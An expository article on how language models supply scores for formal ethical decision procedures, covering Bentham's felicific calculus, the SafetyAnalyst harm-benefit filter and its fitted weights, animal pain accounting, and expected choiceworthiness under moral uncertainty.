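# Language models as the source of numbers in formal ethical decision procedures

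## How a language model's scores enter an ethical decision procedure

A formal ethical decision procedure is an explicit rule for choosing between options on moral grounds. It takes numbers that describe each option, such as how much good it would do or how likely it is to injure someone, and returns a choice or a verdict on a single option. Philosophers have proposed such rules since the eighteenth century. Recently, some designers have begun to take the numbers from a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word).

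The language model serves as the scoring model. It receives a description of the options and gives each one a numerical score for welfare, risk, respect for rights or overall moral acceptability. A separate decision procedure, usually a few lines of ordinary code, then turns the scores into a choice. The same scores always produce the same choice, and anyone can read the rule. A decision procedure that designers put around a scoring model as a safeguard is called a wrapper.

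Whoever writes the rule still makes some of the moral judgements, because they have to settle how much benefit makes up for how much injury, and how much intrusion is too much. Some designs also have the model apply the rule. *UtilityMax Prompting* (Marom, 2026) puts the formula in the prompt and has the model estimate the terms, multiply them and name the best answer, so nothing outside the model checks that the answer follows from the estimates.

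### From Bentham's sum to the language model

These systems descend from the felicific calculus, a method for adding up pleasures and pains that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham set out in the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (printed 1780, published 1789). Bentham weighed a pleasure or pain by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. He also considered the fecundity of the act that causes it, which is the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow, and the act's purity, which is the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not. The seventh factor is extent, the number of people affected.

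For each person whose interests the act affects, Bentham adds up the values of all the pleasures it seems likely to bring, both the first ones and those that follow, and subtracts the values of all the pains. He then combines the results into a balance for the whole community. He did not expect anyone to go through the whole process before every moral judgement, but he wanted people to keep it in view, and thought that a judgement became more exact the closer it came to the full process. However, his chapter gives no unit for intensity and no way of measuring it.

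That gap was still open when programmers turned the calculus into software. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) described a program called JEREMY, which asked its user to rate how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person affected, on a five-step scale from 2 to -2, and how likely that effect was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). It multiplied each rating by its likelihood and added up the products. An action that is somewhat likely to be very pleasant for one person and very likely to be somewhat unpleasant for another scores 2 × 0.5 - 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. They concluded that a machine could follow the theory at least as well as a person, given the same data. They also described getting the data as a general problem for artificial intelligence, and they started with advisory programs partly because such a program can simply ask a person for the numbers.

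People now use language models mainly because a model can supply the numbers that a person would otherwise provide. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) train a software agent using a model's judgements instead of human feedback. They argue that people often cannot supply judgements to a system that acts in real time, and that no programmer can specify in advance a reward for every dilemma the agent might meet. Designers have separate reasons for not letting the model make the decision itself. The system in *SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) judges whether a chatbot request is unsafe to answer. It computes the final sum outside the model so that a reader can see which harms determined the result and an operator can change the weights without retraining anything.

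### Kinds of score and kinds of procedure

A welfare score measures how much better or worse off an option leaves the people it affects. Risk usually requires two numbers, the probability of a harm and its severity. A rights score measures how far an option respects people's claims not to be treated in certain ways, such as their claims to refuse medical treatment or to keep strangers out of their homes.

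Designers score rights separately from welfare because a sum of welfare can outweigh them. Anderson and colleagues raised this objection to their own JEREMY program, noting that one could construct a case in which it would approve killing one person to save five. Their next program, a medical adviser, therefore gave respect for the patient's autonomy its own score.

Some of these quantities are easier to define precisely than others. Marom advises designers to ask the model about events that someone could in principle observe, arguing that the training text describes such events fairly uniformly but uses words like "happiness" or "quality" in many different ways. By this standard, "at least one resident needs hospital treatment within a week of the move" makes a better risk question than "the move is dangerous". A violated right is harder to express as an observable event.

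The simplest decision procedure is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight that expresses its importance and adds the results. If the weights are probabilities, the sum is an expected value. Li and colleagues compute a harmfulness total roughly this way, with 28 adjustable parameters, and warn that simply summing harms and benefits will not ultimately be enough for safe decisions.

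An option's expected choiceworthiness is the average of the scores that different moral theories give it, with each score weighted by the probability that its theory is right. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) explains that maximising expected choiceworthiness treats uncertainty about morality just as decision theory treats uncertainty about facts. Suppose a committee gives utilitarianism a probability of 0.6 and a rights-based theory 0.4. Utilitarianism scores two options 8 and 5, and the rights-based theory scores them 2 and 9. The first option's expected choiceworthiness is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 and the second's is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6, so the procedure chooses the second, provided that a point means the same in both theories.

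A moral constraint rules out an option regardless of its benefits, often because a score falls below a threshold. Marom calls such a condition a gate. By Marom's test, a condition is a gate if an option that fails it completely is out of contention even when it does very well on every other condition. Constraints and sums combine easily, since the constraint can remove options first and the sum can then rank the rest.

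### Getting a number out of a model

The obvious method is to ask the model for a score. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) has models read a moral scenario, write out an argument, and finish with a moral acceptability score from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), where 4 means neither. This method works with any model and requires only one call.

The scores that language models write out tend to cluster on a few values. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to score political texts from 1 to 9. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the campaign advertisements in one set either a 1 or an 8. The researchers suspect that models acquire a bias towards particular tokens in training. The texts posed no moral question, but such a bias would probably affect ethical scores too.

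A second method looks behind the written digit. Before a model emits a token it assigns a probability to every token it might emit, and one can average the numbers on the scale with those probabilities as weights:

s = Σ P(k) × k / Σ P(k), where k runs over the points of the scale.

If the model gives "6" a probability of 0.5, "7" 0.3 and "8" 0.2, its most likely written answer is 6, while the probability-weighted average is 6.7. Licht and colleagues found that this average tracked human judgements better than either the written number or a score fitted to pairwise choices. The method is limited in practice because most commercial providers reveal the probabilities of only the top few tokens (*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, 2026). A number such as 74 may also take up two tokens, which is why Licht and colleagues stopped their scale at 9.

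A variant uses the probability a model gives to a label as the score. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, trained the small language model DeBERTa-v3 to classify acts as permissible or not, and used the probability it gave to "permissible" as one theory's score. This probability is not itself choiceworthiness, as they concede, because a model can be nearly certain that an act is barely permissible.

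The remaining method never asks for a number. It puts options to the model in pairs, asks which is better (or more harmful, or more intrusive), and fits scores to the answers. In the Bradley-Terry model, the most common choice for the fit, the probability that option i beats option j is

P(i beats j) = e^z(i) / (e^z(i) + e^z(j)),

where z(i) and z(j) are the fitted scores. A gap of 1 corresponds to winning about 73 per cent of the time. Only the gaps matter here: adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a fitted score cannot meet a fixed threshold such as 0.70 until somebody ties the scale to a reference case.

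Fitting scores to pairwise judgements also takes many model calls. The system in *From Weights to Words* (2026) collects about 30 judgements per option on each dimension, presents every pair to the model in both orders, and discards the answers that change with the order. Its faster alternative has the model write an integer from 0 to 5. This takes one call per option, but the model's use of the scale is more likely to drift.

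Researchers disagree about how well a single set of scores can summarise a model's choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted scores to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, between outcomes such as lives saved in different countries. The scores correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held out of the fit. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven smaller open-weight models, from OLMo 3 7B to Qwen 3.6 35B. For nearly every pairing of model and task, they rejected the hypothesis that the choices came from a single noisy ordering. For example, when asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman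 over the athlete.

The two results are compatible, because they came from different models and questions, and because a single ranking can predict most choices and still miss a pattern of circular ones. But fitting a ranking produces a score for every option whether or not the choices were circular, and the scores passed to the decision procedure don't show which was the case.

### A worked example: emptying an unsafe building

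A council has to empty a block of flats that its engineers consider unsafe. Plan A moves everyone out in one night. Plan B takes longer and gives residents more say in where they go. A scoring model takes each plan as input and outputs four numbers: the welfare gain W (out of 100), the probability p of a serious injury, the severity S of that injury (out of 100), and a rights score R (between 0 and 1). The council wrote the decision rule, which excludes any plan with R below 0.70 and picks the remaining plan with the highest W - p × S.

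| Plan | W | p | S | R | p × S | W - p × S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0.10 | 80 | 0.74 | 8 | 62 |
| B | 62 | 0.05 | 60 | 0.90 | 3 | 59 |

Both plans pass the constraint, and A wins by 62 to 59.

If the scoring model instead assigns A a 0.15 probability of serious injury, the expected loss rises from 8 to 12, A's total falls to 58, and B wins by one point. B also wins if the probability stays at 0.10 but A's rights score drops from 0.74 to 0.69. A's total is still 62, but the rule excludes the plan, and would do so even if its welfare gain were 100.

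A change of 0.05 in either p or R is enough to change the result. Each increase of 0.01 in p lowers plan A's total by 0.8. A fall in R from 0.74 to 0.70 has no effect, but a fall to 0.69 eliminates the plan. The council's own numbers matter just as much. A threshold of 0.75 would have excluded plan A from the start, and no fact about the building determines whether the threshold should be 0.70 or 0.75.

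### Consistency, calibration and manipulability

Since shifts this small can decide the outcome, the kind of errors in the scores matters. Consistency means that the same case gets the same score when nothing morally relevant has changed. *Incoherent by Design* (2026) examines consistency at the level of whole ethical positions, such as whether a model can apply the principles of deontology coherently when the prompts vary but the underlying conflict, such as truth against consequences, stays the same.

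Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, test a stricter requirement, that answers to different questions about the same options fit one set of values. They asked six models what a described customer would pay for each of two flights, flats or hotel rooms, and separately what price change would make the customer indifferent between the two. The two kinds of question supported opposite choices in 6 of 48 comparisons with Claude Opus 4.8, and in 1 of 48 with GPT-5.5. These are consumer choices, so the results don't show whether moral scores would be more or less consistent. Ford and colleagues add that self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient, because the customer might still reject a perfectly coherent set of values.

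Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 10 per cent happen about 10 per cent of the time. In the building example, calibration applies directly only to p. R also lies between 0 and 1, but it is not the probability of any event, so records of past evacuations cannot confirm its value of 0.74. Manipulability is how far someone with a stake in the result can move a score without changing the facts.

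A score can be good in one of these respects and bad in another. For example, a scoring model would be consistent but badly calibrated if it gave plan A a p of 0.10 every time, in every wording, but one in four of the evacuations it had scored at 0.10 had ended in a serious injury.

A model can be calibrated and still give different probabilities for the same facts when their format changes. Suppose half of a city's evacuations involve tall buildings, where serious injuries occur 15 per cent of the time, and half involve low buildings, where they occur 5 per cent of the time. Given the facts as a table, the model uses the building's height and answers 0.15 or 0.05. Given them as prose, it doesn't use the height and answers 0.10 for every building. It is calibrated in both formats because its probabilities match the frequencies in each. But if the council's block is tall, plan A gets 0.15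 from the table and 0.10 from the prose, so the choice of plan depends on how a clerk laid out the file.

Next, suppose the model is consistent and calibrated on reports by engineers with nothing to gain. A contractor who would earn more from plan A writes the next report and repeatedly mentions the crew's experience and professionalism, in remarks that are true of any crew in the city. If p drops from 0.15 to 0.10, the score is manipulable, and we could not have learned this from the model's good record on disinterested reports.

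A score can meet all three criteria and still be useless for the decision. If one evacuation in ten leads to a serious injury, a model that outputs 0.10 for every plan is consistent and calibrated, and no contractor can influence its scores. The council's rule would then give plan A 62 and plan B 56, and plan B's lower chance of injury would not affect the result.

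## Adding up harms, benefits and suffering

SafetyAnalyst, a filter for unsafe chatbot requests by Li and colleagues, uses a language model to list harms and benefits and a formula to reduce them to one number. The Welfare Footprint Institute, which estimates how much animals suffer, reports the time an animal spends at each of several intensities of pain. It doesn't combine these times into one number because nobody has established how many hours of mild pain equal an hour of agony.

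### The harm-benefit tree

SafetyAnalyst assumes that a chatbot has given the user a helpful and specific answer. The scoring model lists the stakeholders, meaning everyone the answer might affect, from the user to government agencies. For each stakeholder it lists actions that could harm them, and for each action the effects that could follow. It gives every effect a likelihood (Low is under 30 per cent, Medium is 30 to 70, High is over 70), an extent (Minor, Significant, Substantial or Major) and a label of immediate or delayed. Then it does the same for benefits. Li and colleagues call the result a harm-benefit tree.

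For a question about what set off the Rwandan genocide, the tree includes a low likelihood that violent material temporarily upsets the user and a high likelihood that the user gains accurate information.

Each harmful action must fit one of 16 categories, such as deception, child harm or privacy, taken from a survey of government and company policies. Effects fall into 15 kinds, including death and damage to ecosystems. Li and colleagues drew up the list of effects themselves, with help from work on basic goods by the philosophers Bernard Gert and John Rawls.

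Building one tree with GPT-4o took 2,981 queries and cost $3.20. Li and colleagues therefore had five models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1) produce trees for 18,901 requests, and used these to train two copies of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, one to write the harms and the other to write the benefits. For a harmful request, they name 15 stakeholders on average, with about four harmful actions per stakeholder and between three and four effects per action, or roughly 200 harmful effects in total.

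### The formula and its weights

The decision procedure multiplies the weights that belong to each effect's labels, then adds up the products over the whole tree:

H = Σ γ × W(action) × W(likelihood) × W(extent) × W(immediacy)

Benefits enter H with a minus sign, and the system classifies the request as unsafe if H is above zero. Sixteen of the 28 weights belong to the categories of harmful action. Five set how much a lower likelihood or extent of harm counts relative to a higher one, and five do the same for benefits. Of the last two, one discounts later effects and the other (in γ) discounts benefits. Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and the top label on each scale counts as 1.

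Suppose a landlord asks for a letter that falsely tells tenants their lease has ended. This example uses invented weights: 0.6 for deception; 0.5 for Medium likelihood and 0.05 for Low; 0.9 for Substantial extent and 0.8 for Significant; 0.5 for later effects; and 0.08 for benefits.

| Effect | Labels | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants lose money on a hurried move | Medium, Substantial, immediate | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 | 0.270 |
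| A tenant becomes homeless and falls ill | Low, Major, later | 0.6 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.5 | 0.015 |
| The landlord can let the flat sooner | High, Significant, immediate | -0.08 × 1 × 0.8 × 1 | -0.064 |

The branch from the tenants through deception contributes 0.285. The landlord's benefit lowers the total to 0.221, so the request counts as unsafe. But if the scoring model had listed five benefits of that size instead of one, the total would have been -0.035 and the request would have counted as safe.

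The total therefore depends on how many effects the scoring model lists, and on whether it counts one loss as a single effect or as two. Multiplying the averages that Li and colleagues report gives about 410 harmful effects per harmful request for GPT-4o and about 130 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Weights that suit one model's trees may not suit another's, and Li and colleagues fitted them separately for each model they tested.

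They fitted the weights using 500 requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of synthetic prompts, half of them labelled harmful and half benign. An optimiser adjusted the weights to raise H for the harmful requests and lower it for the benign ones. The weights then stayed fixed.

### What the fitted weights imply

Low-likelihood effects ended up with a weight near zero. In the council's choice between two evacuation plans, the chances of serious injury were 10 and 5 per cent. Both would be rated Low, so the risk of injury would count for almost nothing in the comparison. An expected-value calculation would give a 10 per cent chance of a harm one eighth of the weight of an 80 per cent chance of the same harm. The difference matters most for requests where a catastrophe is possible but unlikely.

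The fit also made Minor harms trivial and gave the other three extents equal weight. None of the 28 weights depends on the kind of effect, so a death labelled Major and a damaged reputation labelled Significant add the same amount to H if they follow from the same category of action and are equally likely and equally immediate. Li and colleagues tested how much each label mattered by shuffling it at random across all the trees. Shuffling the extents, which record severity and ought to carry much of the moral content, barely changed the system's accuracy, which went from 90.9 to 90.7 on one set of ordinary requests and from 79.6 to 80.0 on adversarial ones. Shuffling the likelihoods cut the two figures to 82.0 and 74.4.

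This also limits how far an operator can steer the system. Li and colleagues suggest that a business could raise the weight for financial loss, but their formula has no such weight, so the business would have to add one.

A designer can instead write severity into the formula by hand. *SciHazard* (2026) scores a chatbot's answer to a hazardous scientific question as S = H × R × (E + N) / 8. H is the severity of the hazard from 1 to 5, and R is 0 if the chatbot refused and 1 if it did not. E rates how usable the answer is and N how much new risk it adds, both from 1 to 4. Fitting can't remove severity from this formula, but the score then depends on how accurate the severity ratings are. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compares a language model's severity ratings for 100 counselling dialogues with the verdicts of two experts. The ratings matched the verdicts in 78 to 87 per cent of cases, but Cohen's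 kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39. The experts judged only whether a dialogue was harmful, so their verdicts can't show whether the model was right to rate one dialogue 3 and another 5.

SafetyAnalyst counts a benefit 7.59 per cent as much as a harm, so it takes about 13 benefits to cancel one harm when their other weights are equal. Li and colleagues suspect that whoever labelled the WildJailbreak prompts paid too little attention to the value of a helpful answer.

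Defamation received the highest weight of any harmful action, ahead of child harm and self-harm. Li and colleagues interpret the weights as a measure of the safety values of the people or models that labelled the prompts. Probably none of the labellers thought defamation worse than child abuse. This kind of fitting gives high weights to categories that separate harmful requests from benign ones, whatever their moral importance. Violence, for instance, appears in the tree for a harmless history question, which makes it a weaker signal. The weights are probably better understood as predictors of a label, although the formula uses them as if they measured relative moral importance.

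In one of the paper's worked cases, SafetyAnalyst narrowly classifies a question about how phishing scams work as safe. Its total is -0.05, while the totals for the middle half of WildJailbreak requests run from -1.34 to 3.71. The largest harm has High likelihood and adds 0.21. The next two come from the same category of action, have Medium likelihood and add 0.07 each. If the scoring model had labelled either of those High, the total would have risen by 0.14 and the request would have been classified as unsafe. The three largest benefits subtract 0.13 each, which seems to be more than a discount to 7.59 per cent would allow. Li and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

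### How well SafetyAnalyst classifies requests

Li and colleagues compared SafetyAnalyst with other systems on F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flagged requests that are harmful with the share of harmful requests that the system flags. One of these systems, WildGuard, is a model of similar size that outputs a verdict directly. They also simply asked GPT-4 whether each request was harmful, using GPT-4o instead on the two largest test sets.

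| Test set (number of requests) | SafetyAnalyst | WildGuard | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests (100) | 88.8 | 99.5 | 100 |
| HarmBench (159) | 96.1 | 99.7 | 100 |
| WildGuardTest, ordinary (960) | 90.9 | 91.7 | 93.4 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial (796) | 79.6 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| AIR-Bench (5,694) | 88.9 | 87.6 | 84.5 |
| SORRY-Bench (9,450) | 75.4 | 58.2 | 78.2 |
| Average, weighted by number of requests | 81.2 | 71.7 | 81.6 |

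WildGuard beats SafetyAnalyst on four of the six benchmarks in the table on the project's web page, although Li and colleagues write just above it that SafetyAnalyst did better than current moderation systems on all benchmarks. SafetyAnalyst's lead in the average comes mostly from SORRY-Bench, which supplies 55 per cent of the requests and includes languages such as Marathi and Tamil that WildGuard handles badly. If every benchmark counts equally, WildGuard averages 87.0, SafetyAnalyst 86.6 and GPT-4 89.6.

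WildGuardTest is also the only one of these benchmarks that contains safe requests. The other four hold 90 per cent of the requests, and a system that flagged everything would score 100 on them. On WildGuardTest, where flagging safe requests lowers the score, SafetyAnalyst scored slightly below both rivals on ordinary requests and further below WildGuard on adversarial ones.

Li and colleagues do not test the same model with and without the tree and the formula, so their results do not show how much these contribute. The closest comparison is Llama-Guard-3, which also builds on Llama 3.1 8B but gives a verdict directly, and averages 64.6. This is some evidence that the tree helps a small model, but SafetyAnalyst also learned from the output of much larger models, which could explain the gap. SafetyAnalyst takes 6.12 seconds per request, against 0.22 for WildGuard. All the models compared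 are much less capable than those of late 2026.

The contents of the trees did worse than the verdicts. Li and colleagues asked 126 paid online annotators whether each entry was plausible or reasonable. The figures below show the share of favourable answers for the trees that SafetyAnalyst itself generated, excluding annotators who were unsure.

| Entry | Harms | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The effect itself | 54.4% | 56.1% |
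| Its extent | 70.0% | 59.8% |
| Its likelihood | 73.4% | 65.9% |
| Its immediacy | 76.5% | 74.2% |

Raters judged harmful effects implausible in nearly half of their ratings, although Li and colleagues describe broad agreement. Larger models did not reliably do better, with 55.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 72.1 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A system can still classify well despite implausible entries, because a tree contains some 200 harmful effects and their total may mostly reflect how many likely harms the model can generate. But the tree is also supposed to explain the verdict to a reader, which requires the individual entries to be right.

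Li and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. Some requests are ambiguous, such as one for help in understanding self-harm without advocating it, and the right label depends on a community's standards. In other cases, the tree is deficient. When asked for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under one, which can give them botulism, SafetyAnalyst did not list any physical harm to the babies. No choice of weights can correct that omission, because the formula weighs only the harms that are listed.

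*A Human-LLM Teaming Framework for Privacy Risk Analysis* (2026) assigns this problem to a person. A language model drafts the harm trees and the likelihoods, and a human expert looks for evidence for each branch, searches for missing branches and makes the final judgement on likelihood and severity. This process suits a planned review of a welfare scheme better than a filter that must judge each chat message in seconds.

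### Cumulative pain

SafetyAnalyst's extents have no unit, so nothing says how much worse Major is than Substantial. A "Major" harm may also befall one person or a million, and language models' own ratings may flatten such differences further. The Welfare Footprint Institute measures suffering in time instead. Its method rests on a notation that Alonso and Schuck-Paim (2021), in *Pain-Track*, presented as a way to record how a patient's pain changes over time. They split an experience into segments, estimate how long each one lasts, and spread a probability over four intensities:

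- Annoying pain does not disrupt daily life.
- Hurtful pain disrupts it without preventing the sufferer from functioning.
- Disabling pain prevents most functioning or enjoyment.
- Excruciating pain is so bad that many people would rather die than bear it.

The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Technical Definitions* uses "pain" to mean any unpleasant feeling, including hunger, fear and boredom. It calculates cumulative pain at a given intensity by multiplying the duration of each time segment by the probability of that intensity during the segment, then adding the results.

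Alonso and Schuck-Paim illustrate this with a patient's broken leg. For the first 60 minutes, they give Excruciating pain a probability of 10 per cent, Disabling 70 per cent and Hurtful 20 per cent. The second segment below is invented to complete the sum. It lasts ten hours, with probabilities of 20 per cent for Disabling, 60 per cent for Hurtful and 20 per cent for Annoying.

| Minutes of pain | Excruciating | Disabling | Hurtful | Annoying |
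|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 minutes | 6 | 42 | 12 | 0 |
| Next 600 minutes (invented) | 0 | 120 | 360 | 120 |
| Cumulative pain | 6 | 162 | 372 | 120 |

If the same figures held for cattle and one animal in ten in a herd broke a leg, the average member of the herd would suffer a tenth of each total, including 0.6 minutes of Excruciating pain. The whole Excruciating total depends on a single estimate of 10 per cent, so halving that estimate halves the total.

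When the Welfare Footprint Institute estimates six minutes of Excruciating pain in an hour, this could mean that one animal in ten endures it for the full hour, or that there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them do. Its *Frequently asked questions* explains that the available evidence mixes differences between individuals with uncertainty about the intensity, and that the institute cannot separate the two. The institute also adds up overlapping experiences, so an animal that is lame and short of breath for an hour accumulates two hours of pain. It regards such totals as an upper bound.

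Omissions have the opposite effect. *The Welfare Impact of Heat Stress in South American Beef Cattle*, which applies the method, covers only the discomfort of being too hot and leaves out the illnesses that heat causes. As the Welfare Footprint Institute points out, leaving a condition out amounts to giving it a value of zero. The babies in the honey example also, in effect, counted for zero, though nobody had chosen to leave them out.

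### From four totals to a choice

Four separate totals don't always show which of two options is worse. The Welfare Footprint Institute gives the example of birds that suffer 1,000 hours of Hurtful pain in one housing system and 5 hours of Disabling pain in another. The second system is worse only if Disabling pain is more than 200 times as bad as Hurtful pain. The institute leaves that judgement to whoever uses the figures because it says science has not yet answered the question.

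The Welfare Footprint Institute's estimates for chickens show how much can depend on the weight given to each intensity of pain. When a slaughterhouse sets its electrical stunning to limit damage to the carcass, the average broiler (a chicken raised for meat) suffers 70 seconds of Excruciating pain. Lameness causes the average fast-growing broiler about 193,000 seconds of Disabling pain and 805,000 of Hurtful pain, but no Excruciating pain. The Institute calculates that to prioritize better stunning over reducing lameness, someone would have to consider Excruciating pain roughly 3,000 times as bad as Disabling pain, or over 14,000 times as bad if Hurtful pain counted equally with Disabling pain. Two people who set the ratio at 100 and 100,000 will therefore choose different reforms, even if they both accept all the Institute's estimates.

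SafetyAnalyst also uses exchange rates of this kind, but an optimiser set them. The institute's approach makes the gap in our knowledge easier to see, but it leaves some choices undecided until a person supplies a ratio.

### Drafts and repeated runs

Filling in a Pain-Track by hand requires reading everything relevant on an animal's behaviour, physiology and response to painkillers. The institute offers Hedonic-Track, a customised version of ChatGPT that drafts a Pain-Track for an experience such as the surgical castration of piglets. Companion tools draft descriptions of how animals are kept and estimates of how many animals a problem affects.

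The Welfare Footprint Institute's *AI assisted tools* tells users to treat the output as a structured draft and a starting point for investigation, and to have experts review it before any important decision. It says that anyone who cites a result should label it an AI-generated draft and state that it is not an estimate by the institute. It also tells users to ask a tool the same question in several conversations, because the answers vary, and to report the median and range when a figure summarises several runs.

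The institute has published one small comparison of the tool's estimates with those of its researchers. In *Can AI power the Global Mapping and Quantification of Animal Suffering?*, Alonso and Schuck-Paim ran Hedonic-Track ten times on the castration of piglets without pain relief. Overall, the tool's estimates fell within the researchers' range for every intensity except Annoying. But three of the ten individual estimates for Excruciating pain, and five of the ten for Disabling pain, did not overlap with the researchers' estimates. Alonso and Schuck-Paim advise averaging about ten queries before relying on the result. They do not say which version of the underlying model they used.

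They compare averaging ten runs of one model to seeking a consensus among several researchers. The comparison holds only in part, because the runs share the same training and blind spots. Averaging reduces the scatter between runs but does not remove any error they share.

Agreement with the researchers is also a limited test of the tool's accuracy. The Welfare Footprint Institute says that no one can yet check any welfare framework's estimates of intensity and duration against direct evidence, and it cites a study in which 24 experts independently scored the same welfare hazards and agreed very little. Alonso and Schuck-Paim contrast their situation with that of AlphaFold's developers, who could use known protein structures to train their system to predict others, whereas there is no collection of animals whose feelings are known. The piglet comparison therefore shows only that the tool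 can roughly reproduce the institute's reasoning in one case, and piglet castration is better studied than most procedures.

### Comparing species

So far, the four intensities apply only within a species. Excruciating pain in a shrimp would be the worst pain a shrimp can feel, which may or may not be as bad as torture is for a human. Alonso and Schuck-Paim, in *The (Ψ) Interspecific Affect GPT*, distinguish two unknowns: the highest intensity a species can feel, and whether different animals have the same amount of experience in an hour of clock time.

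They built a second customised ChatGPT to address the first unknown. The model first assesses whether animals of a given species or wider group could plausibly feel anything. It then gathers evidence and proposes the highest human level of pain that the animal could plausibly reach. Its instructions tell it to consider whether the evolutionary benefits of such intense states would have outweighed their drawbacks, whether an animal with little control over its feelings might suffer more intensely for that reason, and whether conflicting evidence calls for a wider range. Finally, it must argue as strongly as it can against its own conclusion. The tool does not rank species or compute moral weights.

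The tool assumes a low ceiling on how intense an animal's feelings can be when there is no positive evidence of intense feeling. This matters because there is little evidence either way for many invertebrates, so a low ceiling may only reflect how little anyone has studied them. Alonso and Schuck-Paim reply that the ceiling answers a scientific question, and that decision-makers may still want to err on the side of caution because of the harm that underestimating suffering could do. A decision procedure that uses the ceiling as an input will not include that caution unless a designer adds it.

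A commenter on their post raised the more basic objection that feelings are unobservable, so any physical sign chosen to stand for them is largely arbitrary, and it would be better to look only at what animals can do. Alonso and Schuck-Paim answered that a system can avoid damage and learn from it without anything feeling bad. They also argued that some signs are more informative than others, and that researchers can establish which ones are through experiments and by checking whether different kinds of evidence agree.

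If there is a sharp line between animals that are sentient and animals that aren't, two organisms with almost identical biology can fall on opposite sides of it. A procedure that first judges sentience and then counts only felt suffering would then give one of them no weight.

Even an accurate ceiling on pain intensity would not be enough to convert one species' pain into another's. A charity choosing between a reform for shrimp and one for hens could get both ceilings from the tool, but it would still have to decide how many hours of milder pain outweigh one hour of more intense pain.

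## Combining moral theories and enforcing rights

A charity that decides how many hours of mild pain equal an hour of agony is still assuming that suffering is what matters. Someone who thinks that people or animals have rights may reject the whole calculation. A designer who doesn't want to take sides can have the scoring model score each option separately under several moral theories, then let the decision procedure combine the scores.

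### Expected choiceworthiness and its two difficulties

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that someone unsure which theory is right should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

EC(A) = Σ C(T) × CW(A, T)

C(T) is the credence in theory T (the probability that it is right), and CW(A, T) is the score that T gives option A.

The formula needs a common unit. In the earlier committee example, the second option won by 6.6 to 5.6 after the rights-based theory scored the options 2 and 9. If that theory had used a scale a quarter of the size, its scores would have been 0.5 and 2.25. It would have recommended the same option just as strongly by its own standards, but the first option would have won by 5.0 to 3.9. Asking a language model to score the options from 0 to 10 under every theory only hides the problem, because a 9 means only "near the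 top of this theory's scale". MacAskill and his co-authors give separate chapters to theories that only rank options and to comparisons between theories.

Even with a common unit, a theory that almost nobody believes can determine the choice if it assigns high enough stakes to the options. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* illustrates it with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The robot can see a collapsed person in the room on the right. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they are at home. Utilitarianism favours the left room, where the robot would save two people on average. Under its version of deontology, which bases morality on duties, the robot must save the person it can see.

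| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | -1 | -2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | -10,000 | -1,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | -100.99 | -11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it is 99 per cent confident in a theory that favours going left. With these credences, deontology decides the outcome whenever its two scores differ by more than 99, and here they differ by 9,000. If a scoring model had written -100 and -10 for deontology, the robot would have gone left, because left would have scored -1.99 and right -2.08. So the decision can depend on how many zeros the model happens to write when it expresses a strict duty as a number.

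The same paper proves that, whatever theories are already in the sum, one can add another that settles the ranking, however small its credence, if its scores are far enough apart. The paper offers two replacements for the average. A trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest scores, up to a fixed share of the credence. With a share of 10 per cent, it drops deontology here, and the robot goes left. The weighted median is never fanatical, but it lets any theory with more than half the credence determine the ranking, however much is at stake according to the others.

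### Expected choiceworthiness with language-model scores

Another way to stop a theory from dominating is to rescale its scores, as Takeshita and colleagues did with the output of language models. Their procedure first merges theories that share a unit. If a theory only ranks the options, each option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The procedure then divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, multiplies them by the theory's credence and adds up each option's results across theories.

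Ideally the standard deviation would come from a representative range of actions, so that a choice could still count as unusually important under a theory. Takeshita and colleagues found such a range hard to select and used only the options under comparison. If a theory scores two options differently, dividing the scores by their standard deviation always leaves the same gap between them, whether they began as 5.1 and 5.0 or as 10,000 and 1. If three theories have equal credence and the procedure rescales each one separately, the result is a majority vote, which prevents fanaticism only by ignoring the stakes.

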